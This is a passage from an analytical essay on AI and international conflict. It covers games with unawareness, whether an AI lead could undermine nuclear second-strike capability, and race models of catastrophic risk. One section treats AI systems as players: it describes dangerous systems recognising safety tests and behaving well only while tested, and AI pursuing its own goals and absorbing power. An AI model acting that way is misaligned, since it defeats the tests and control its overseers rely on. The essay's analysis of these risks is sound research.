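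Analysts can also work backwards from a surprise. *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) describes a program that takes an unexpected outcome and searches for beliefs that would have made each side's choice reasonable. This might help an intelligence service that can't make sense of a rival's behaviour, although it doesn't show that anybody held those beliefs. The program also draws every move from a list that the analyst supplies. A historian or an attacker with a secret plan can put the surprising move on that list, but the side about to be surprised can't, because it hasn't thought of the move.

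### A hidden way to block retaliation

Suppose an attacker would gain 5 from an attack if it blocked the defender's retaliation and lose 10 if it didn't. The attacker has found a way to block retaliation that works with probability 0.9. An attack is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 10 = 3.5 to it, so it attacks. The defender believed that retaliation was certain. It correctly calculated from that belief that an attack would be worth −10 to the attacker, so it thought deterrence was secure.

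If the attacker gains G when it blocks retaliation and loses L when it doesn't, attacking has a positive expected value whenever the probability of blocking is above L ÷ (G + L). In the table, G is 5 and L varies.

| Loss from retaliation | Blocking probability at which an attack breaks even | Value of attacking if blocking works 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 66.7% | 3.5 |
| 100 | 95.2% | −5.5 |
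| 1,000 | 99.5% | −95.5 |

If retaliation would be terrible, deterrence therefore has a wide margin for moves the defender hasn't thought of. When the loss is 100, a secret method that works nine times out of ten isn't reliable enough to make an attack worthwhile.

The attacker also has to know how good its method is, and it may have no way of testing the method without giving it away. That uncertainty might make it more cautious. But if it would lose 100 from retaliation and wrongly puts the probability of blocking at 96%, it will attack, although at the true probability of 90% an attack is worth −5.5 to it. (Whether anyone could block retaliation by a major nuclear power is a question about actual forces.)

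### Games with unawareness

Halpern and Rêgo (2007), in *Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players*, built a theory of this kind for games that unfold move by move. One of their motivating cases is a war in which one side has a technology the enemy is unaware of. They describe the game as the modeller sees it, along with each game that some player might take to be the real one. At every point they record which sequences of moves the player is aware of, and this awareness can grow, for example when an opponent does something unfamiliar.

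A strategy in this theory specifies what a player would do in each version of the game. In a generalised Nash equilibrium, each of these choices is the best reply to the other players' choices in the same version. Halpern and Rêgo proved that every game of this type has such an equilibrium.

The theory gives an attacker with a hidden way of blocking retaliation two plans, which are to attack in the real game and to hold back in the game the defender has in mind, where an attack is worth −10. Both plans belong to the same equilibrium. The defender correctly predicts what the attacker would do in the defender's version of the game, but the attacker is playing the real one, so an equilibrium here doesn't mean that the players' expectations will come true.

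Unawareness can also keep both sides from reaching a good outcome. In Halpern and Rêgo's opening example, A can stop, which gives each player 1, or pass the move to B. B has a reply that would leave both better off, but A doesn't know about it and expects another reply that would leave A with 0, so A stops. Similarly, a government might refuse an arms agreement because it has never heard of the inspection method that would make the agreement work.

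Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper published a related framework in 2013. It contains a family of game trees, some richer than others, and at each moment a player reasons within one of them. A player reasoning within a richer tree can also work out what a player in a poorer one would do. As Schipper recounts in *Discovery and Equilibrium in Games with Unawareness* (2021), the three rejected equilibrium for such games. Equilibrium makes sense if players have had time to learn how the others behave, which they can't have done with a move that is new to them. The framework assumes only that players choose rationally and, as far as they can, expect the same of others.

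Sometimes a player suspects that there is a move it hasn't thought of. Halpern and Rêgo represent this with a "virtual" move, which the player can't describe but whose consequences it can roughly estimate. They compare this to the way chess programs search some distance ahead and then estimate how good the position is. Suppose the defender thinks there is a 5% chance that the attacker has some unknown means of blocking retaliation and would use it, and that a successful attack would reduce the defender's payoff by 50. The defender should then be willing to give up as much as 2.5 for safeguards or a settlement that would remove the danger. Halpern and Rêgo suggest that such suspicions may encourage peace overtures. They could just as well encourage a preventive attack, and the theory doesn't explain where the 5% comes from.

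Once the defender learns of a new possibility, it has to revise its old beliefs to make room for it. Bayes' rule, the usual way of revising beliefs, only shifts probability among possibilities already under consideration. In 2013, Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule for adding new ones, called "reverse Bayesianism", in which the old possibilities keep their odds relative to one another. Suppose a planner thinks any attack has a 60% chance of coming by missile, 30% by sabotage and 10% by cyberattack. If the planner then discovers a fourth method and gives it 20%, the older figures shrink to 48%, 24% and 8%, and missiles remain twice as likely as sabotage.

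The rule doesn't determine the 20%. It also fits badly when a discovery changes the relative likelihood of the older possibilities. If someone found a way to locate hidden submarines, for example, a missile attack would become more likely relative to sabotage.

### Learning by playing

Schipper distinguishes learning, in which a player rules possibilities out, from discovery, in which a player adds possibilities it had never conceived of. In his simplest example, an employer can do a job herself or delegate it. She knows of two things the worker might do, and delegating is better for her in either case. But the worker has a third option that she doesn't know about, which gives him a payoff of 10 and her nothing. She delegates, gets nothing and finds out about the option. The next time, she does the job herself. Schipper calls her original game "self-destroying" because playing it rationally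 leads her to a discovery that changes her view of the game.

If the same players keep playing, they eventually stop discovering new moves, because nobody forgets a move they have seen and the number of possible moves is finite. Schipper proves that every such process ends in a "self-confirming" game, in which nothing that happens surprises anyone.

People may still not know everything. In a longer version of the example, the worker avoids one option because he doesn't know how well the employer could respond to it. He never sees the response, so they both keep missing the outcome they would like best.

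Opponents can also hide a move. Germany used the Enigma cipher machine throughout the Second World War, while Polish and then British codebreakers read many of its messages. German investigators looked into suspicious losses several times, but they blamed spies or radar and did not discover the codebreaking in years of war. The British encouraged such explanations, for instance by sending an aircraft to "find" a convoy whose route they already knew.

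A war that one side may not survive offers even less chance to learn. Schipper's result requires the same players to meet repeatedly. The employer loses one day's profit and can use what it learned the next day, but a defender that learns its retaliation can be blocked only when an attacker blocks it may not survive to use the lesson. The list of moves also has to be short enough for the players to discover them all. If AI research keeps producing new ways to fight, a few encounters between great powers will reveal very few of them.

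States have partial substitutes for their own experience, including other countries' wars. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia and attacked bombers on their airfields. Other air forces that park their bombers in the open could learn from that attack without suffering one. A state can also search for what it has missed. Schipper sketches a game in which a player that suspects it is unaware of something tries a move that would otherwise look inferior, to find out. Exercises in which one team tries to defeat its own country's defences are a less destructive way to do this than a war.

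### "AGI Calvinball"

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon criticizes much of the debate about unknown AI capabilities as "AGI Calvinball", after the game in the comic strip *Calvin and Hobbes* whose players invent the rules as they go. If people may suppose that AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow, the possible threats are endless and nobody can defend against them all. The only rational policy would then be to destroy all AI research everywhere, by force if necessary. Even racing for the capability wouldn't make sense, because nobody could trust their own government with such powers.

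Fearon illustrates this with an imaginary exchange about what AGI might do. If AGI could break into a country's nuclear command system, the country could cut the system off from outside networks. Fearon has no answer to the possibility that AGI could brainwash or blackmail the people who run the system, but he doubts that nuclear weapons would be among the five worst problems in such a world. If AGI made missile defence perfect, its owner's enemies could smuggle bombs in, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Asked what would happen if AGI could detect all smuggling, Fearon replies, "That would really be something." Whoever proposes the threats can always win an exchange like this, and it doesn't help anyone decide what to do.

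He suggests starting from what even a superintelligence couldn't do, or would struggle to do. Physics rules out some things, such as travel faster than light. Randomness puts others out of reach. If a general chooses among ten routes by rolling a ten-sided die in private, no amount of intelligence gives an opponent better than a one-in-ten chance of naming the route beforehand. (The protection lasts only until the order goes out, and it is no help if the opponent can guard all ten.)

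Complexity and missing information limit prediction too. Fearon doesn't expect any AI to forecast next week's lottery numbers, or to know whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because these outcomes depend on many small events that nobody can observe. An AI could give probabilities instead, but nobody has data to check them against for an event that has never happened.

Fearon's other limit is human organisation. Even a brilliant design for a drone swarm depends on factories, training and thousands of small decisions by people who want different things and don't reveal all they know. Some of the obstacles are mathematical, so a cleverer designer can't remove them. For example, Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual preferences into a collective choice can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions.

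Fearon points to a RAND working paper by Edward Geist and Alvin Moon, *What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do* (2025), which discusses the limits that physics and computational complexity place on computers. Computational complexity concerns how quickly the work of solving a problem grows with the problem's size. A planner who has to make 300 yes-or-no decisions faces about 2 × 10⁹⁰ combinations, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe and too many for any computer to check.

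But such limits rule out less than they seem to, because a problem solver may not need to check every combination. The German army's Enigma had about 159 quintillion possible settings, far too many to try, but codebreakers found shortcuts, such as using the fact that the machine never encoded a letter as itself. Complexity results also often concern guaranteed, exact solutions to the hardest cases, while an attacker may need only a good solution to one case.

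Fearon grants that his bounds aren't tight. A comment on the forum LessWrong, *superintelligence is not omniscience*, argues for separating the question of what no AI could do from the question of how far AI could surpass humans. Its example is an AI that could do the work of ten trillion unusually clever people, each thinking a hundred times faster than normal. Such an AI still couldn't predict a lottery, but it could presumably find a great many moves that no general staff has thought of.

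Fearon's argument is strongest against drastic policies that rest on one imagined weapon. Anyone who proposes a preventive war, or a crash programme to win the race, should have to say what the capability is and how it would overcome these limits. The argument is weaker as a reason to expect no surprises.

### Preparing for a threat without naming it

A defender can work out how reliable an unknown move would have to be to make an attack worthwhile, and then make that reliability harder to reach. In the example where the attacker loses 10 if the defender retaliates, a hidden method has to block retaliation more than two-thirds of the time. If the defender has several means of retaliating, any one of which would be enough, and the method has an independent 90% chance of stopping each, its chance of stopping all of them is 81% with two means, 73% with three and 66% with four. Since 66% is just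 under two-thirds, four means restore deterrence even though the defender doesn't know what the method is.

But if the four are copies of one design with one flaw, the method will stop all of them or none, and the probability stays at 90%. Adding one means of a different kind, which the attacker could stop only half the time, would cut it to 45%, so adding a different kind of means can help more than adding copies.

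Reserves help in a different way, because a commander can decide how to use them after the surprise. On 16 May 1940, with German tanks across the Meuse, Winston Churchill asked the French commander, Maurice Gamelin, where his strategic reserve was. By Churchill's account, Gamelin answered that there was none. One army might have served as a reserve, but Gamelin had sent it towards the Netherlands. France could have held it back even if nobody had predicted an attack through the Ardennes.

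This is the best reply to the Calvinball objection, and Fearon accepts much of it. He recommends redundant communications and secure control systems even against today's technology. At a January 2026 meeting described by the Federation of American Scientists (2026), members of Congress and outside experts took a similar approach to AI policy. They discussed "no-regrets" actions the American government could take against misuse, proliferation and loss of control, and possible warning signs of more general and autonomous systems.

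Deciding how much to spend on general preparation still requires a probability that nobody can derive. A rival may also see new and varied forces as preparation for an attack. And diversity gives no protection against an attack on something all the forces share, such as the few leaders who would have to order retaliation. This is partly why Fearon's case of brainwashing or blackmail is much harder to answer than the others.

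### Players missing from the list

In Halpern and Rêgo's theory, a player's version of the game can leave out other players as well as moves. Models of states competing over AI often leave out the companies that build it. In March 2025, Mitre asked a Senate subcommittee what the government would do if a leading company announced a model that could do the work of a million top programmers (*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, 2025). In that scenario, a company has the capability before any government has decided what to do about it. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson likewise describes two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and the other between two superpowers.

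A company may finish a system when its government would not. Suppose finishing would earn the company 3 but create a 20% chance of an attack by a rival, which would cause the country a loss of 100. If the company would bear only 10 of that loss, finishing is worth 3 − 0.2 × 10 = 1 to the company but 3 − 0.2 × 100 = −17 to the country. The rival's threat would deter the government but not the company. The government could use licences or penalties to bring the company's decision in line with the country's interest, but only if it knew what the company was building.

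For now, though, companies have more in common with a faction inside A than with another state. Some state's police can reach their staff and data centres, and none of them has nuclear weapons. Their position might change if A's government came to depend on one company for much of its strength. Fearon cites a warning by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar that the head of an AI project, or a head of state, could use an AI workforce loyal to one person to seize power. In the same collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe want leading companies to join states in a cartel that would set and enforce standards for military AI.

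AI systems might become players too. Mitre and his RAND colleague Joel Predd include artificial entities "with their own agency" among their five problems. Fearon says he has no considered view on this problem. Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, argues in "Control Inversion" that superintelligent agents "would absorb power, not grant it". If he is right, the models are wrong about who has grown stronger. A third claimant to the province has appeared, so A's own chance of winning it hasn't risen to 0.8.

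An analyst can treat a system's malfunctions as chance, but a system that adjusts its behaviour to get around people's precautions needs to be modelled as a player. Suppose one system in a hundred is dangerous, and a test catches 90% of the dangerous ones. One system in a thousand is then dangerous and undetected. If the dangerous systems can recognise the test and behave well during it, the test catches none of them, and the proportion rises to one in a hundred.

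Deterring such a player would be difficult. Nobody knows what an AI system would regard as a loss, and destroying one copy might matter little if others were running elsewhere. A's promises would also be less credible. The ordinary commitment problem is that A might later choose to break its word, but an AI pursuing its own goals might prevent A from keeping its word even if A wanted to.

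## Could a lead in AI undo nuclear deterrence?

In the coalition models, a state with more than half of all resources can eliminate everyone else. Nuclear weapons weaken this link between resources and survival. Even if state A produced nine-tenths of the world's output, it couldn't safely conquer state B as long as B could destroy A's cities after absorbing an attack. Whether a very fast-growing state could dominate the other great powers therefore depends largely on whether they would keep their second-strike capability as it grew.

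### From a wrestling match to an auction

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon argues that they would. His main example is North Korea, which has a tiny economy and less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's and 2% of China's. Before 1945, such a state would have been nearly helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another great power. Fearon considers today's North Korea quite secure against invasion. The United States has thousands more warheads, but that advantage hasn't helped it make Kim Jong Un's government give up its own.

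The example doesn't isolate the effect of nuclear weapons, because nobody invaded North Korea between the 1953 armistice and its first nuclear test in 2006 either. For most of that time, it had a treaty with China and enough artillery to devastate Seoul. The example is better evidence about coercion, since much richer states have tried and failed for two decades to make North Korea disarm.

Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, in which size, strength and skill decide the outcome. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A side that is losing on the battlefield can still raise the bid.

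Suppose A wants a concession and B's government is fighting for survival. Getting its way instead of backing down is worth 5 to A and 50 to B, and nuclear war would leave either side 100 worse off than backing down. Standing firm makes sense for a side as long as the risk of war is below v ÷ (v + L), where v is the value of getting its way and L is its loss from war. A will therefore accept a risk of up to 4.8%, and B up to 33%. A's economy and army don't appear in the formula, so making them ten times larger doesn't change the risk A will accept unless A can use them to reduce L.

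Nuclear deterrence protects only some countries. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and the rest either rely on an ally's promise or have no nuclear protection. An ally probably values another country's territory less than its own. Fearon expects AGI to help its owner take land from non-nuclear opponents, much as drones helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh, and perhaps territory that a nuclear power doesn't consider vital. A state with a large lead in AI might therefore dominate most countries without challenging another nuclear power's deterrent.

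### How a lead might cancel retaliation

To dominate nuclear powers as well, A would need to disarm them in a first strike or block nearly everything they fired back. In a 2025 *Foreign Affairs* article, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, examined whether an AI lead could make this possible. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, they explain that A could try to destroy B's weapons, intercept them in flight, or stop B's leaders from ordering their use.

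Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The oceans cover tens of millions of square miles, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines make very little noise. In 2009 two submarines carrying nuclear missiles, one British and one French, collided in the Atlantic, apparently without either crew detecting the other vessel. AI might help a navy combine faint signals from many kinds of sensor and direct large numbers of underwater drones. But *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz 2026) points out that such drones have little power and can't easily communicate under water. Monitoring even the narrow passages that British and Chinese submarines must use would take so many sensors that it would require better batteries and electronics as well as better AI.

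Russia and China also carry missiles on large trucks, and AI seems better suited to finding these because intelligence agencies already collect more satellite images than their analysts can study. But a truck can drive away while A is processing an image and sending missiles. The area it could be in grows with the square of the delay, so halving the delay still leaves A with a quarter of the area to cover. Even without good AI, B can also hang netting over roads, build decoys and drive the trucks faster.

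Missile defence has to work within about half an hour, against warheads travelling at some 20 times the speed of sound. Govind Pimpale, an AI policy researcher who is much more worried than Fearon, writes in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that the United States has 44 interceptors, each with a 55% chance of hitting. If it fired four at each incoming missile, it could engage only eleven missiles, and would have a 63% chance of stopping them all if the interceptors' failures were independent. According to Winter-Levy, a system that might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's, could cost around $3.5 trillion over 20 years. An opponent can also avoid missile defences altogether. Fearon thinks American defences are partly why Russia developed Poseidon, a very long-range, nuclear-powered torpedo.

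Attacks on command systems are the hardest to assess, because governments keep the details secret and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. The American system has more than 150 components, and some states have command bunkers 700 metres underground. A cyberattack might disable part of such a system for a while, but the weapons would still exist, so A would have to destroy them before the system recovered.

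Some states have also prepared for the loss of their leaders. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister with instructions for this case. The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand. By most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff didn't respond. To prevent retaliation, A would have to defeat these arrangements too, and it may not know exactly what they are.

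### Why 99% isn't enough

A disarming strike has to destroy almost all of the other side's nuclear weapons at once. Suppose B has 100 weapons or launch sites, any one of which could do A unacceptable harm, and A has the same independent chance of destroying each.

| Chance of destroying each target | Chance of destroying all 100 | Average number that survive |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | 10 |
| 99% | 37% | 1 |
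| 99.9% | 90% | 0.1 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 0.01 |

If A has a 99% chance of destroying each target, it is still more likely than not to miss at least one. The survivor may be a submarine, which can carry as many as 200 warheads by Winter-Levy's figure.

Failures in a real attack wouldn't be independent. If each target still has a 99% chance of being destroyed, but all 100 attacks succeed or fail together, A has a 99% chance of complete success and a 1% chance of destroying nothing. If half of the failures come from a shared fault and half from separate mishaps, the chance of complete success is about 60%. So for a given reliability, correlation makes complete success more likely but failure much worse. A flaw in software that all of B's forces use would help A in this way.

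Shared faults on A's side differ because they also make the system's reliability uncertain. Suppose A's planners are 95% sure that their system finds 99.9% of B's 100 targets, but think there is a 5% chance that B's decoys have fooled it and it finds only half. The chance of complete success is then 86%. There is also a 5% chance that about 50 targets survive, and buying more missiles doesn't reduce that chance.

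A realistic test might reduce this uncertainty, but nobody can rehearse a disarming strike against a real opponent. A can test components, but it would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95% confident that a component fails less than once in a thousand uses, and those trials wouldn't include B's efforts to deceive it. Fearon can't see how even AGI could reliably estimate the odds for an operation with thousands of uncertain steps. AGI could run better simulations, but they would rest on what A already believed about B.

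Winter-Levy describes two views on whether A needs complete success. Most academics think that if a tenth of Russia's or China's weapons got through, the result would be so terrible that "winning" would mean nothing. American policy has long favoured what strategists call damage limitation, on the grounds that losing two cities is very different from losing twenty.

The auction shows why this dispute matters. If A could reduce its loss from nuclear war from 100 to 10, it would accept a risk of up to 33%, the same as B, instead of 4.8%. A would gain a lot of bargaining power even if it couldn't disarm B completely. But the first few warheads might do most of the harm. If destroying 90% of B's weapons reduced A's loss only to 60, A would accept a risk of up to just 7.7%. Similarly, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), the gain needed to justify a first strike rises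 with the damage that retaliation would do.

The size of B's arsenal also matters. A strike that destroyed 90% of B's warheads would leave 100 out of 1,000, but only five out of 50. An AI lead would therefore endanger small nuclear powers well before large ones.

### If research and production became cheap

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) accepts that the obstacles to a disarming strike have kept deterrence safe so far, but argues that they are mostly matters of cost and that AI could remove them. If a missile costs $1 million and an interceptor costs $10 million, missile defence is uneconomic. If AI cut the cost of the interceptor to $100,000 while the missile still cost $1 million, building interceptors would make sense. Pimpale thinks AI could cut the cost of military hardware by a factor of ten by the mid-2030s, which would also make it affordable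 to watch the oceans and roads from space.

A tenfold fall in costs is a lot to expect. Pimpale supports his argument with the accounts of two launch companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. They spend 28–48% of their money on research, 21–22% on administration and 31–51% on production. If AI made research and administration free, costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production would also have to become about 70–80% cheaper. Pimpale replies that much of the price of components pays for research and testing. For example, a device that satellites use to find their orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand.

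B also has cheaper options than building more missiles, such as adding decoys. Suppose A can't tell warheads from decoys and has to fire at both. If B adds 19 decoys at $20,000 each to a $1 million missile, it spends $1.38 million. A then has to fire 20 interceptors, which cost $2 million even at $100,000 each. AI might then learn to recognise the decoys, and B would have to improve them.

But A might not need a favourable ratio. If its economy were 20 times the size of B's, it could spend $10 for every $1 B spent and still use half as large a share of its output as B did. This is a weakness in Fearon's claim that economic growth gives no meaningful military advantage over a nuclear-armed state. The claim holds as long as no amount of money buys a reliable defence or a disarming strike, and a state that had outgrown the rest of the world could try spending far more on either than anyone has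 before.

The submarine scenario of Pruet and colleagues is about speed instead of cost. In it, undersea sensing makes a century's worth of ordinary progress between 2030 and 2040, far faster than navies can replace their submarines.

Pruet and colleagues offer this as an illustration and don't forecast dates. They list how much AI will speed up military science as an open question. Their example also assumes that a century of ordinary research would make submarines much easier to find, which isn't obvious, because seawater limits what any sensor can detect. A navy can also respond without waiting for a new submarine, by changing where it patrols, using decoys, or relying more on other weapons. Winter-Levy cites a study by Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least 20 years, even allowing for such moves and countermoves.

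Fearon cites Edward Geist's argument in *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023) that combining data from many sensors well enough for a disarming strike may be computationally intractable, and that B can always make the problem harder with decoys and other deception. If Geist is right, even unlimited spending would not make such a strike possible. Winter-Levy isn't sure he would go that far. But a disarming strike leaves little room for approximate solutions, so Geist's argument is more persuasive here than as a general limit on what AI can do.

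Horowitz also doubts that AI will make launchers and submarines easy to destroy, but says the risk will be greater if AI and related technologies advance faster than most experts assume. AI has already done so in at least one field, mathematics. In a 2017 survey that Horowitz cites, the average AI researcher expected it to take about 45 years for AI to do mathematical research, but by 2026 it was settling famous open problems. Horowitz's doubts about tracking submarines rest largely on the limits of batteries and underwater communications, which have improved much more slowly.

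### Windows of vulnerability

B might lose its second strike only temporarily. Suppose A discovers a much better way to analyse satellite data that it already collects, and needs 12 months to test the method and build it into its war plans. B learns about it after six months and needs another nine to respond. A is ready in month 12 and B in month 15, so B is vulnerable for three months. If B found out only when A was ready, it would be vulnerable for nine months.

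Windows like this can last longer. From the 1960s to the 1980s the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisier than American ones and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the open Atlantic. The Soviet Union was slow to adapt. But the United States could never have destroyed all Soviet nuclear forces at once, and it didn't try.

The length of a window depends partly on what B can see. Winter-Levy points out that thousands of new sensors or interceptors would give B plenty of warning, whereas B might not notice better analysis of existing data. Very fast progress in AI would make windows more likely, although A's military would still have to test the new methods and persuade its leaders to trust them. Pimpale estimates that a state with a sufficient lead would need two to five years to build what it needed. If so, B would have time for simple countermeasures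 but not for a new generation of submarines.

B's level of alert also matters. In peacetime, Russia and China keep most of their mobile launchers at known bases, and most countries have only some of their submarines at sea. Pimpale therefore considers a surprise attack more feasible in peacetime than during a crisis. B could remove much of this peacetime vulnerability within days by dispersing its forces, long before it could counter A's technology, but it would have to pay for the higher alert and accept more accidents.

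The models of preventive war suggest that a temporary advantage would tempt A most to strike, because A loses it by waiting. But A would be risking its cities on an untested plan. Fearon thinks a premeditated strike is unlikely and worries more about an intense crisis in which each side fears that the other will strike first.

B's vulnerability would become permanent only if A could keep answering every countermeasure faster or more cheaply than B could produce new ones. Pimpale thinks better AI would let A do this. Much depends on the size of the lead. IAPS notes that no particular threshold of AI capability would give the United States supremacy over China, and that China is unlikely to lose its position if its AI remains nearly as good. If the follower were only months behind, both sides would be using AI to improve their countermeasures.

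### What rivals believe

A would want to be nearly certain before it attacked, while B might change its nuclear posture on a modest suspicion. AI could therefore make accidental nuclear war more likely even if it leaves deterrence intact. Karl Mueller's distinction between strategic reality and leaders' beliefs is especially important here.

Mistaken beliefs about a rival's AI capabilities are hard to correct. In 1949 American and British aircraft collected radioactive samples that proved the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, and even then some senior American officials didn't want to believe it. The Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* argues that there is unlikely to be an equivalent test for a breakthrough in AI. In *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, Erica Lonergan (2025) sees a great deal of hype about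 how military AI will transform deterrence, especially from people in the industry. If rival governments believe the hype, they may respond to capabilities that don't exist.

Horowitz expects beliefs about a new technology to go through stages. People often trust it too much at first, then too little after some failures, and with experience their expectations come to match what it can do. Horowitz considers the first stage the most dangerous. At that stage, A might overestimate its ability to find B's weapons, or B might rely too heavily on AI to warn of an attack.

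The less a state trusts its second strike, the more it will be tempted by such uses of AI. It might prepare to launch as soon as it detects incoming missiles, or give local commanders authority to fire. Rendall and colleagues think automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and see the Soviet Dead Hand system as a precedent. They grant that AI might also make decisions more rational. Horowitz adds that faster detection could give leaders more time to think.

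In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a malfunction. Suppose a warning system produces one serious false alarm a year. If officers catch 99.9% of these, the chance of a mistaken launch over ten years is about 1%. If they come to trust the system more and catch only 99%, the chance rises to nearly 10%. A seemingly tiny drop in how reliably officers catch false alarms can therefore matter more than a large improvement in A's ability to find submarines.

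B could instead make its forces harder to destroy, as Fearon recommends, but this may set off an arms race. Daryl Kimball writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) that the United States, Russia and China are already upgrading their arsenals. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, expired in February 2026, and Kimball says the American government has not engaged constructively with either rival since then. B's new weapons might restore its deterrent, but there would be no treaty limits to reassure A about how many B meant to build.

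### Would this be a decisive strategic advantage?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage even against nuclear deterrents. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) treats this claim as part of a wider view that a lead of months could become permanent. Patell and Guest note that a decisive strategic advantage requires reducing the expected harm from retaliation below a disastrous level. They cite several analyses, including a then-forthcoming one by Coates, for the view that the technical conditions for this are very demanding.

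A would also have to disarm every other nuclear power that might resist. If it had an independent 90% chance of disarming each of three rivals, it would have a 73% chance of disarming all three. It would then have to stop them from rebuilding. Winter-Levy doubts that technological superiority gives this kind of control, and points to American defeats in Vietnam and Afghanistan. But those wars depended on how many soldiers the United States would send and for how long, and a state with capable robots and AI surveillance might not face the same limits.

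On present evidence, Fearon is probably right about large nuclear powers that have varied forces and whose rivals are only a few months ahead. Pimpale's case gets stronger as A's lead grows from months to years, as A's economy outgrows B's, and as B's arsenal gets smaller.

A might also gain lasting dominance without threatening B's nuclear forces. Winter-Levy accepts that new forms of competition could bypass nuclear weapons. In Forethought's scenario, for example, one country outgrows the rest and claims most of the resources in space. B could threaten nuclear war to stop this, but it would be risking its cities over resources it had never owned. A would have reason to doubt the threat, particularly if A expanded in small steps, none worth a war to B.

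## Does a shared risk of catastrophe slow the race for a decisive capability?

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side expecting a war to ruin its own country too. A race to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) could carry a similar danger, because if A lost control of its system, the result might be as bad for A as for B. By the logic of deterrence, both sides should slow down, and slow down more if the potential catastrophe is worse. Some formal models of AI races support this. In another model, a worse catastrophe makes no difference or even makes both sides hurry.

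### Cutting precautions to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents a model that many later ones build on. Each team building AI has some level of capability and chooses a level of precaution from 0 (none) to 1 (full). Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus precaution finishes first. The winner's level of precaution is also the probability that its AI is safe, so a team that wins with a level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster for everyone.

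Suppose two teams each think the other's success would be as bad as a disaster, and dropping every precaution helps a team as much as going from the lowest possible capability to the highest. If nobody knows how capable either team is, each takes half of the possible precautions, and the risk of disaster is 50%. With five teams, the risk is 80%. If there are two teams and both know exactly how capable each one is, the risk is 67%, because a leader with a rival close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

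Less hostility makes the teams more careful. If each valued the other's success half as much as its own, the 50% risk would fall to zero. The teams are also more careful when a disaster would be worse. If winning is worth 1 and losing 0, lowering the value of a disaster from 0 to −1 changes their choices exactly as much as that drop in hostility. So in this early model, the prospect of mutual disaster restrains both sides.

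### Why the cost of catastrophe can drop out

The finance scholar David Tan reaches the opposite conclusion in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a 2025 paper revised in May 2026. In Tan's game, two states are close to finishing AGI, and each compares deploying it first with letting the other deploy first.

In a simplified case, a new system has a 50% chance of working as intended. If it works, it is worth 100 to the state that deployed it and nothing to the other. If it fails, each state loses 200. Deploying the system also reduces the deploying state's payoff by 10, whether or not it works.

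- Deploying is worth 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 200 − 10 = −60.
- Letting the rival deploy is worth −0.5 × 200 = −100.

Each state therefore wants to deploy first, even though it expects to lose 60 if it does. The expected cost of the catastrophe is 100 either way, so it doesn't affect the choice. The gain from going first is 0.5 × 100 − 10 = 40. If the catastrophe cost each side 2,000, the expected values would be −960 for going first and −1,000 for not going first, and the gain would still be 40.

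In this case, a state prefers going first once success is worth more than 20, but deploying has a positive expected value only above 220. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region". A worse catastrophe raises the upper limit but not the lower one, so the region grows. Someone deciding for both states would count the loss twice and wait until success was worth 420.

In Tan's model, waiting would help because the chance of success rises with time spent on safety research. If two years of research gave the 50% chance, four years would give 75%, and deploying would be worth 15 instead of −60. But neither state can safely wait the extra two years unless the other does too.

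If each side thinks it is the more careful one, the catastrophe no longer drops out of the comparison, and it makes the race worse. Suppose A thinks its own system has a 50% chance of working and B's has only a 40% chance. Letting B deploy is now worth −120 to A, so A's gain from going first rises from 40 to 60. If the catastrophe is worth −2,000, the gain rises to 240. Tan calls this extra gain a "saviour premium" and notes that the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have all justified building advanced AI partly by saying that others would do it less responsibly.

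Tan contrasts this with a nuclear standoff, where the damage from war still affects the decision to attack because a state that doesn't attack stays at peace and gets a payoff of 0. With the same numbers, a first strike would be worthwhile only if success were worth more than 220. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, concludes that mutual destruction is "merely a baseline condition" in the AGI race and no longer deters anyone.

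But the contrast arises because the nuclear state chooses between attacking and peace, while the AGI developer chooses between deploying and watching its rival deploy. A nuclear state certain that its rival was about to launch would also have a reason to attack first, like Fearon's gunslingers. And an AGI developer whose rival was going to hold off would have a reason to wait.

### If the rival might hold back

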